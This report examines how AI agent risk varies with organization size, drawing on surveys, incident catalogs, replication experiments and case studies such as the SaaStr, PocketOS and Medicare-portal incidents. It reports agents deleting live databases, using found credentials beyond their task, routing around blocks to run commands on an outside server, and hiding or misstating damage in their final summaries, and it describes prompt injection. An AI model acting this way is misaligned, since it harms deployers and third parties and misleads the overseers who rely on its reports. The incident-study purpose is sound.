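| A formal cybersecurity policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
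| A continuity plan that covers cybersecurity | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% |
| Staff training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| A review of immediate suppliers' risks | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| An outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

The first four measures rise steadily with size, as expected from the fixed cost of supervision. The figures for large businesses are less certain because the sample included only 155 of them. Monitoring is also more common in large businesses, 91% of which used security monitoring tools or tracked user activity, compared with 48% of all businesses. Backups are an exception, used by 90% of large businesses and 88% of all businesses.

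Small firms also have fewer specialists. DSIT asked to speak to the person most responsible for cybersecurity, and in micro businesses only 3% of these people had an IT job; more often they were the chief executive or owner. Many small and medium businesses make up for this with an outside provider, and some told DSIT they valued its round-the-clock cover. Such a provider might spot an intruder at night but probably wouldn't notice an agent had paid a genuine supplier twice.

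None of these figures measures how closely anyone watches an agent. An owner who reads the bank statement every evening is supervising a payments agent, even without a written policy, and a large company may have a policy and an activity log that nobody reads. In LangChain's 2024 survey, companies with fewer than 100 staff favored tracing, a record of each step an agent takes, over other controls. This is some evidence that small firms do watch their agents, but LangChain sells a tracing product, and a trace reveals a wrong payment only after the agent has sent it. Larger companies used more controls overall and tended to test agents before customers saw any responses.

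Small firms report different levels of control over AI. One micro business told DSIT that its deployment of AI was "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary" because the company was small. But a small administration business interviewed for DSIT's security survey wanted the AI equivalent of an accountancy qualification before it would give an AI security product access to its spreadsheets. Another small business ran only a tightly restricted chatbot on its website.

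In DSIT's AI survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking of what it produces, and 2% reported none. Most of them used AI to generate text, which people check when they edit a draft before sending it. If an agent sends emails itself, someone has to set up a check. Businesses seem to have prepared little for this. In the DSIT security survey, only 24% of businesses that used or were considering AI had security practices to manage its risks, and 31% had no plans to introduce any. Those figures cover businesses of every size.

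### Unsanctioned agents in large organizations

Large firms may look stricter than they are. Their policies cover the agents they know about, but employees may use others without permission, a practice often called shadow AI. For its AI survey, DSIT questioned whoever was responsible for technology, and it acknowledges that this method cannot detect shadow AI.

Many large businesses could not tell the ONS how extensively they used AI or what share of their employees used it. The ONS suggests that this may simply be harder to assess in a large business. Even so, it is indirect evidence of the problem, because a company that doesn't know how many of its staff use AI probably can't list every agent they run.

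ONS also found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with at least ten staff reported using it. Some of these employees may be using tools that their employers haven't adopted. But a gap could appear even if none of them did, because firms that adopt AI tend to employ more people. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, and these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

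A large organization is more likely to have unsanctioned agents even if its employees are as careful as a small firm's. If one employee in 100 runs one, a ten-person firm has about a 10% chance of having any, while a company with 1,000 employees would have about ten. The owner of the small firm is also more likely to hear about an unsanctioned agent.

Agents a company has approved can still have more access than they need. An agent that works through an employee's account may have all of that employee's access, including access left over from a previous position. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check stopped it. In a company with thousands of accounts and no such check, another overly broad role could easily go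 unnoticed.

Strict rules can reduce supervision if staff find ways around them. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted Anthropic's automated check because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers toward bypassing permission checks entirely. When engineers do bypass the checks, some of a company's agents run unsupervised even though its rules require approval for every action.

Large firms do have better tools for preventing this. In DSIT's security survey, 96% of them restricted administrative rights to specific users, compared with 73% of all businesses. Claude Code lets administrators lock the permission setting for a whole organization. But these controls only work on software the company manages, so they may miss an agent that an employee runs from a personal account.

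Large organizations probably have more unsanctioned agents in total, but these figures don't show that they have more per employee. A ten-person firm can find out in one meeting which agents its staff use, while a company with 1,000 employees would have to search its login and payment records, because its written policy lists only approved agents.

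## What do incident records show about where agents cause damage?

Surveys give a rough picture of what organizations let their agents do but contain little about what goes wrong, which incident catalogs record. Two research teams published such catalogs in September and November 2026, and one also rebuilt many of the incidents to see whether current agents would repeat them. Neither team describes a field for the size of the organization that deployed the agent, so any comparison of small and large organizations depends on individual cases and on how they became public.

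### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Each record needed a retrievable source and a quotation from it that established what happened. The researchers set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

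In 184 of the 487 records, a real person or organization suffered a consequence. The others mostly describe weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because the researchers documented no harm to any customer.

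The main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Real harm occurred in 81 of them (24%). The share was 8% both for assistants and for agents that needed approval for consequential actions, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The pattern is very different when the records are split by how each event became public, so these shares alone don't show that approval prevents most harm.

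| Records with real harm | Assistant | Approval required | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures and attacks in real use | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

Agent failures in real use usually harm someone, while weaknesses that researchers find and report almost never have. Researchers supplied 23 of the 25 records on agents that needed approval, which is why so few of those records involve harm. The share involving harm is higher for fully autonomous agents because more than half of their records come from real use.

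Kumar and colleagues therefore say that the figures do not identify an effect of autonomy. When they adjusted the full catalog so that each group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. They also put little trust in the adjusted figures, because the main analysis has only two real-use failures of agents that needed approval.

These figures are also shares of records, not of agents in use. If a clerk rejects an agent's faulty payment, there is usually no incident to report, so the registry misses most cases in which approval worked. It therefore can't show whether approval prevents harm.

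A few prolific sources can also change the results. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding them raises the overall share of records involving real harm from 24% to 31%. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

The registry also has little data on the factors that organization size stands in for. The researchers could not establish which tools the agent had access to in any of the 487 cases. For 390 records, the sources contain no information on how well controls worked, and data on financial losses was too sparse to analyze.

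### Where agents failed

The second catalog comes from the ROGUE-AI project. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They used AI agents for most of the searching and labeling, and had them compare each report with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own investigation. They confirmed 168 reports as recorded and another 76 after corrections, usually to a number, date or model name.

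Two reports conflicted with their sources. One was a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

The researchers then kept the 199 verified incidents in which the agent's own choice led to the harm and which they could rebuild without training a model. The table shows where these happened and two of the causes, untrusted instructions and wrong targets. An untrusted instruction is text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or email, that the agent follows as if it were a command. Attackers sometimes plant such text deliberately, which is called prompt injection. A wrong target means the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount.

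| Setting | Incidents | Untrusted instruction | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 67 | 27 | 21 |
| Developers' tests of their own models | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Add-on tools for agents | 28 | 9 | 0 |
| Enterprise agents | 17 | 15 | 0 |
| Web browsing | 17 | 12 | 0 |
| Personal assistants | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| Payments and trading | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Several agents working together | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Customer service | 5 | 2 | 0 |
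| Cloud operations | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Coding agents account for a third of the incidents and most of the wrong-target incidents. Programmers were early users of agents, often give them access to live systems and are used to writing about software failures in public, so these counts don't show that coding is the most dangerous use. Payment agents account for only ten incidents, but there may be fewer of these agents, so the low count doesn't show that they are safe. Incidents labeled "enterprise" may involve small companies, which can buy the same business software as large ones.

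Many of the 199 incidents were researchers' demonstrations or developers' tests. Only 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those had no attacker. Two of the 72 were prompt injections, although prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. Data loss was the most common harm, in 32 of the 72. The most common causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), meaning the agent took a high-impact step for which a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit. One agent that was supposed to send a small amount of cryptocurrency misread the unit and sent tokens worth $441,000.

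For most deployers, then, an ordinary task going wrong is more likely than an attack. A company could defend its invoice agent against malicious emails and still lose money because the agent read a price in yen as dollars.

Incident reports often lack the details a deployer would most want. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two older databases. The reports rarely documented approval requirements or the range of permitted actions consistently, so the researchers could only sort the incidents into low and high autonomy. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred at both levels. The databases are also far from complete. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both.

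### Repeating the mistakes

The cause given in an incident report may be wrong. To test the reported causes, Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline, in 108 versions. Nearly every version had a matched control that was identical except that it lacked the blamed hazard. In their version of a database deletion at SaaStr, a community for software companies, the user reports a bug. The project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix deletes 1,206 real records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

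The researchers ran agents based on five current models three times in each condition, and a program checked the final files or accounts for damage. The models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. Of the 108 versions, 32 gave statistically clear support for the reported cause and 23 gave weaker support. In 51, no model caused harm at first. The researchers later reproduced the harm in 39 of those with older models, more time or missing product details, which brought the share of versions in which harm occurred to 89%.

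The choice of model mattered much less than the situation. Differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained 2%. A deployer choosing among these models would probably reduce harm more by separating its test and live databases than by switching models. Newer models may still help. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the team later tested on 63 of the versions, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

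In these tests, no model caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm its actions first. But the simulated user approved only actions that the task required, so the result shows what approval can achieve if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Anthropic's paid testers, by contrast, missed most dangerous commands.

The experiments measure how often an agent causes harm when a hazard is present, not how often organizations have such hazards. Suppose an agent causes harm in a quarter of the sessions where its tests could delete live data. If one company has this hazard in 1 of every 1,000 sessions and another has it in 4 of every 1,000, the same agent will cause harm in one of every 4,000 sessions at the first company and one of every 1,000 at the second. Small organizations could be at greater risk if they more often mix test and live systems, and large ones could be if they have more forgotten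 connections between systems. Neither team measured which of these two hazards is more common.

### Three small deployers

The hazard at SaaStr was the shared database. In July 2025, SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

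SaaStr's account describes five problems, the biggest of which was that development work and live data shared one database. Lemkin had not known this. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the data. Afterward the agent wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported, and said he should have challenged the agent's answer.

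Replit responded by automatically separating development and live databases, improving its restore function and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation helps every customer, including those who would not have thought to ask for it. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, has taught more than 100,000 people, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so the club reaches many more people than its size suggests. Grigorev, who blogs as alexeyondata, explained what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

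In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his systems with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud services and keeps a file of what exists. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate, but he put it in the same setup as the course platform to save $5 to $10 a month.

Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop. The laptop lacked the file in which Terraform lists existing infrastructure, so Terraform began creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied over the old file. The agent switched to that file, which listed the real course platform, and ran a command to destroy everything listed.

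Grigorev was watching and could have stopped the command, but he let it run because the agent's explanation seemed logical. Live monitoring had worked an hour earlier, when a long list of new services looked obviously wrong, but it failed when the danger came from a file he hadn't seen the agent replace.

The command deleted two and a half years of student work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours. He had upgraded his support plan to get a faster response, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. He now keeps independent backups, has turned on deletion protection and runs every Terraform command himself.

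PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with a password or key. It searched for another key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

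PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. Crane argues that Railway offered no way to restrict a key. Railway disputes this. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower keys existed but admits that the option wasn't obvious when creating a key. He also admits that Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its website but immediately carried out those requested directly by software. Railway has since extended the delay to software requests.

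PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and spent the weekend helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings. Railway then recovered the missing data, as PocketOS's founder announced on April 27 (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). PocketOS's written rules against destructive actions had not stopped the agent, but a key that could only change web addresses would have stopped it.

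### Two large companies

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, used the company's coding agent Kiro to make some changes. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and caused a 13-hour outage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarizes the report.

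Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption affected one service, which customers use to view their costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. It calls the event user error and attributes it to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the employee had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

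Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have deleted the same environment. The agent is still relevant, because a badly configured role does no damage until somebody or something uses it. Whether a deployer blames the role or the agent, the practical lesson is that the agent had access to more than the employee's work required. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, and it reports no data loss.

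Wang, Alam and colleagues tried to recreate two cloud incidents, the Kiro and DataTalks.Club deletions, and no model repeated either one. This doesn't show that the agents were blameless, because the published accounts leave out much of the conversation and the system messages that preceded the final command, and the researchers had to guess at them.

Meta's 2026 incident exposed data rather than deleting it. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyze a technical question from the company's staff forum, and the agent posted a wrong answer there without approval. An employee followed it, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they weren't authorized to see. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

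Meta says nobody mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Meta also stresses that the agent only gave advice, which an employee could have checked. The agent's permission to post was limited and seemingly harmless. There was no check before the agent posted or before the employee changed access to the data.

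An earlier case at Meta shows that the deployer can be hard to identify. An employee let OpenClaw, an open-source agent, sort her inbox, and it deleted more than 200 emails after losing her instruction to only suggest deletions. A catalog could list the deployer as Meta, which has tens of thousands of staff, or as the employee alone.

### What the cases have in common

An organization's size explains little about how these incidents began. At SaaStr, PocketOS and Amazon, the agent could access live systems it didn't need for its task. At DataTalks.Club, a shortcut that saved Grigorev at most $120 a year allowed one command to affect two unrelated projects. Separate databases, keys with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would have prevented most of the damage, and none of these requires a large staff.

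Size seems to matter more after the damage is done. The three small deployers depended on a hosting company's tools or staff to recover. Grigorev waited about a day for Amazon to restore his data, and Crane waited more than a day to learn whether Railway could recover his. Afterward, Amazon could add a second reviewer to each change, while Grigorev decided to do the work himself.

These accounts don't establish that small deployers usually recover, because the founders who wrote them still had businesses. A company that lost its only copy of its customer records might close without publishing anything.

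### Why incident counts are not rates

These cases can't show whether small or large organizations have more incidents per agent. Even a catalog that recorded size perfectly couldn't show this without also counting the agents each group uses. Suppose such a catalog listed 60 incidents at small organizations and 40 at large ones. The table gives the incidents per 10,000 agents under two assumptions about how many agents each group uses.

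| Agents in use | Small organizations | Large organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 at small, 800,000 at large | 3 | 0.5 |
| 800,000 at small, 100,000 at large | 0.75 | 4 |

Both rows have the same number of incidents, but agents at small organizations are six times as likely to have one in the first row, while agents at large organizations are more than five times as likely in the second. Large firms are much more likely to use AI, but there are far more small firms, and no official survey counts the agents at either.

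The number of agents may not be the best denominator, because an agent that makes 40,000 payments a day has many more chances to fail than one that makes 30. A rate per action would account for this, but it would still count a duplicate $50 payment and a deleted database as one incident each. Kumar and colleagues also give each event or campaign one record, however many people it affected.

Trends are also hard to interpret without knowing how many agents are in use. In Wang, Alam and colleagues' catalog, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, there may have been six times as many of them, or more journalists may have been looking for such stories.

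### Which incidents become public

Differences in how incidents become public make small deployers look worse than they are. Founders of small companies have good reasons to publicize an incident. Crane posted while his data was still missing, tagged Railway's executives, and asked reporters to contact him. Lemkin was already writing about Replit for an audience of software founders. Neither needed permission from a legal department. Journalists, not the companies, first reported the incidents at Amazon and Meta. If no customer asked about Amazon's outage, as the company says, the public might never have heard of it without the newspaper's sources.

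Other pressures, though, make incidents at large companies more likely to become public. Even a minor error at Amazon is news, and a large company has thousands of employees who might talk to a reporter. If an agent at a ten-person plumbing firm pays a supplier twice, the bookkeeper asks for the money back and nobody writes about it. Large AI developers also publish the results of their own tests, which helps explain why 30 of the 199 incidents come from such tests. In one of them, the most widely covered incident in the catalog, OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

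Legal duties to disclose incidents also distort the records. Kumar and colleagues cite an older database of security breaches whose compilers warn that such duties skew its contents. A company with public shareholders may have to announce a loss large enough to matter to investors, while a private firm with two owners has no investors to inform. But this threshold can also keep a large company's incidents out of the record. A $400,000 loss could close a small business but be far too small for Amazon to mention to shareholders. Where a law protects personal data, even a small firm may have to report a leak, but often only to a regulator or the people affected. A mistaken payment may not trigger any of these duties.

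Differences in reporting can reverse a comparison even when the number of agents is known. If small and large organizations each used 500,000 agents, the 60 incidents reported at small organizations and the 40 at large ones would suggest more risk at the small ones. But if the public learns of one in ten incidents at small organizations and one in 50 at large ones, the real totals are 600 and 2,000. If those proportions are reversed, the totals are 3,000 and 400.

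Some incidents never reach a catalog because the deployer doesn't notice them. In the ROGUE-AI experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the damage in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. A business that relies on its agent's summary could miss the damage unless a supplier or customer complains. An owner who checks the bank account every evening may find more incidents than a company that reads only the summaries, and so appear to have a worse record.

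Published entries can also be out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" at PocketOS, although Railway later recovered the data. Nearly a third of the reports that Wang, Alam and colleagues checked needed a correction.

The catalogs would be more useful for setting limits if reports described the agent's permissions, the approval it needed, the size of the loss and the time to recovery. To compare small and large deployers, regulators or insurers would also need to know how many actions the agents took without incident. Each deployer can already get that figure from its own logs and measure its own error rate, but nobody can yet calculate a reliable rate for organizations of its size.

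## Can one organization's permissive agents harm others?

When PocketOS lost its database, the car rental companies that used its software lost their bookings, although none of them had deployed the agent responsible or chosen its permissions. An agent can harm other organizations in at least five ways. A supplier's agent can damage its customers' data or interrupt their service. Someone who steals an agent's credentials can use them to enter partners' systems. An agent can act on a stranger's website or account. Agents may pick up bad behavior from other organizations' agents. Many deployers can also fail together because they use the same model.

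How much an organization can do about these risks depends on who controls the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent and can stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organizations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace, and none can control the others' agents. In open environments, agents work across public infrastructure with no central authority. A retailer, for example, can quickly shut off its own invoice agent. If a supplier's agent misbehaves on a shared ordering platform, the retailer has to ask the supplier or the platform to act. If an unknown agent floods the retailer's website with false orders, the retailer may not know whom to ask.

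The framework is about agents that interact with other agents, but a deployer's control ends at the same boundary when its agent interacts with another organization's ordinary software.

### Suppliers' agents

Suppose a bookkeeping firm with four staff pays bills for 150 clients, and its agent can send up to $5,000 a day from each client's account without approval. One faulty update could misdirect $750,000 in a day. If the firm has $50,000 in reserves, its clients will bear most of the loss unless their banks recover the money. The owner may have thought the limit was modest because $5,000 is not much for any one client.

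SaaStr lost its database partly this way, because Replit supplied both the agent and the shared database. Customers often learn about such defaults only after something goes wrong.

Clients can limit the damage without knowing anything about the agent, though. If a client pays its bills from a separate account that holds $2,000 and has no overdraft, the bookkeeper's agent can't lose more than $2,000 of the client's money, whatever limit the bookkeeper has set.

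### Stolen credentials

An agent that works in a partner's system needs a credential. This is often an access token, a string of characters that lets one program use another without a password. Anyone who steals the token can do whatever it permits, whether or not the agent is running.

Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, runs AI chat agents on companies' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers. Between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025, attackers used tokens they had stolen from Salesloft to export large amounts of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's security researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected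 organizations.

The attackers then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. A company whose staff had once pasted a cloud key into a support request could therefore lose much more than its sales records.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect the two products but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention that tokens had already been stolen. On August 28, Google reported that the theft also affected other connections and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. For those eight days, a customer that had connected Drift only to its email had little reason to think it was at risk.

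The attackers used the tokens directly and didn't rely on a mistake by any AI agent, so having a person approve each of the chat agent's actions would have made no difference. The breach does show why permissions matter. In Google's email service, the attackers could reach only the accounts that a customer had specifically connected to Drift. A customer that had connected one shared sales mailbox therefore risked far less than one that had connected every employee's.

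Salesloft claims to have more than 5,000 customers, according to Krebs on Security. One theft of tokens from Salesloft affected hundreds of organizations because of its connections to those customers, not because of its own staff or revenue. A company with 20 employees could hold just as many tokens.

### Agents on a stranger's website

Salesloft's customers had chosen to give Drift access, but Services Australia, the government agency that runs the Medicare health program, had not chosen to give OpenAI access. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The agent ran into repeated blocks and looked for ways around them.

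Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it turned to a Services Australia website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

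OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or deleted anything. Australia's deputy prime minister called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and the information has since become public. But a research task the government had no part in forced it to close the portal, which was popular with researchers, move the data to more secure systems and begin a forensic investigation.

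The delay in reporting the incident made things worse, because anyone else who discovered the weakness during the summer could have used it too. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not tell Services Australia until September 10, almost 12 weeks after the event. It did so by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on September 15.

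People disagree about whether the agent broke in at all. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that the website's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have been following the site's own directions. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also doubted that the event was a hack in the normal sense. OpenAI's email weakens this defense, since a visitor to a public page doesn't normally make the server run instructions or create files. Both accounts could be true if the open address let visitors run instructions that should have been blocked. In that case the site was badly secured, but the agent still did something its deployer had not intended.

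Neither organization noticed at the time. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security says that if one of the best-resourced AI companies couldn't see its own agent probing someone else's system, other organizations should assume they can't either unless they monitor their agents in real time (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

Agents have affected other outsiders in similar ways. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, describes how OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face's platform during a test of their maximum hacking ability. Researchers also found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure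 rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Researchers say the agents also reached at least 12 other websites (Nolan, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026).

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concluded that the Medicare incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the government's preparedness. The department expects more such incidents.

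### Bad behavior that spreads between agents

An agent can also influence other agents without accessing their systems, because they act on what it sends them. Reid and colleagues warn that such interactions can cause failures that no single organization's controls can address, but they note that the evidence on how these failures happen is incomplete.

Suppose a parts supplier lets its inspection agent work unsupervised, and the agent starts marking deliveries as inspected without inspecting them. A manufacturer's receiving agent reads these records and sees that they are accepted. If the receiving agent copies the behavior, the manufacturer's own inspection records become unreliable even though the manufacturer never loosened its agent's limits. A clerk who approves each record might not notice, because a false record looks the same as a true one. Even if the receiving agent doesn't copy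 the behavior, the manufacturer may install parts that nobody has inspected.

It is unclear how often an agent would copy another company's agent in this way. Agents at separate firms usually exchange only orders, invoices and messages, which may not show how the other agent did its work. They also have different instructions, and a firm can restart its agent with a clean memory each day. The risk is probably greatest where agents from several firms work on a shared project and can read the whole record. Reid and colleagues would call this a federated setting, in which the manufacturer can't retrain or shut off the supplier's agent but can control what its own agent reads.

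### When many deployers fail together

A fault in a widely used model can affect organizations that share only a vendor. Suppose 1,000 firms each use a payments agent that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day, and each failure sends five wrong payments. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails each day, and banks have five payments to recover. If a shared model makes all the agents fail on the same day, there are no failures on an average of 999 days out of 1,000, but banks have 5,000 payments to recover on the other day.

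Shared failures are worse than scattered ones, even when the average number of wrong payments is the same, because all the victims need the same banks, vendors and specialists at once. If 5,000 wrong payments go out together and the banks' staff can trace only 50 a day, the last victims will wait 100 days, and the recipients may have spent the money by then.

Using several vendors might not help much. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt a version of the Medicare incident and ran agents based on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The agents used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 control runs. Models from four competing developers can therefore make the same mistake in the same situation. The experiment doesn't explain what happened in Australia, though, because OpenAI's email describes a different method that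 needed no account.

A shared vendor can also fix a problem for every customer at once, as Replit did after SaaStr's loss. If those customers had built their own agents, each would have had to discover the danger separately.

Financial supervisors are worried about dependence on a few technology companies. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, spoke to six people familiar with the supervisors' work, some of whom said that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability. Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks how they use advanced AI and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank want banks to improve their recovery plans. The people quoted are anonymous, and they describe fears without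 estimating how likely a shared failure is. Recovery plans are still a sensible response, because a bank can prepare to work without its agents for a week even if it can't predict what would stop them.

### Why lax partners can discourage protection

A firm may see little reason to pay for controls on its own agents if its partners can expose it to harm anyway. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) worked out when that reasoning makes sense. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen checked bags. Even if it screens all its own passengers' bags, it can lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 arrived in a transferred bag that neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow airport had inspected.

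The same model can apply to two firms whose agents can reach each other's systems. An unprotected firm has a probability *p* of suffering a loss *L* through its own agents, and a probability *q* of passing a loss of the same size to the other firm. Protection costs *c* and prevents a firm's own agents from harming either firm, but it does not block harm from the other firm's agents.

Suppose *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *L* = 100 and *c* = 9, with money in thousands of dollars. Here *q* is larger than *p*, as it might be if the agents work mostly in the other firm's systems. The table gives the expected cost to one firm.

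| | Partner is protected | Partner is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for protection | 9 | 29 |
| Firm does not pay | 10 | 28 |

If the partner is protected, the firm faces only the risk from its own agents. Protection is worthwhile if *c* < *pL*, and since *pL* is 10, the firm should pay the 9. If the partner is unprotected, protection is worth less, because a fifth of the time the partner causes the loss that the firm paid to prevent. The condition becomes *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, and since the right side is 8, the firm should not pay. In the table, 29 is the cost of protection plus an expected loss of 20 from the partner. The 28 is the expected loss without protection, made up of 10 from the firm's own failures and 18 from the partner when the firm has not already suffered the loss.

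Two outcomes are therefore stable. If both firms protect themselves, each pays 9, and either would do worse by stopping. If neither does, each has an expected loss of 28, but a firm that protected itself alone would raise its expected cost to 29. Both firms prefer the first outcome, but they can remain in the second if each expects the other not to protect itself.

More partners can make this worse. Kunreuther and Heal also consider computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. If a firm in such a network had ten unprotected partners, each with a 0.2 chance of passing on the loss, protection would be worth only about 1.1, compared with about 8.2 in the airline version, where a bag goes to only one of the ten other airlines. A leaked password is more like the computer infection, because thieves can use it against many firms, while a misdirected payment is more like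 the bag, since the money can be in only one wrong account.

One firm's caution can also lead others to be cautious. If protection cost one firm 7 instead of 9, that firm would pay for it regardless of what its partner did, because 7 is less than 8. The partner would then face no outside risk and would have reason to pay the 9. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives general conditions for this kind of tipping among firms that differ. Tipping requires that each firm be able to harm the other, so if a client's agents can't harm its supplier, the client's caution doesn't change the supplier's calculation.

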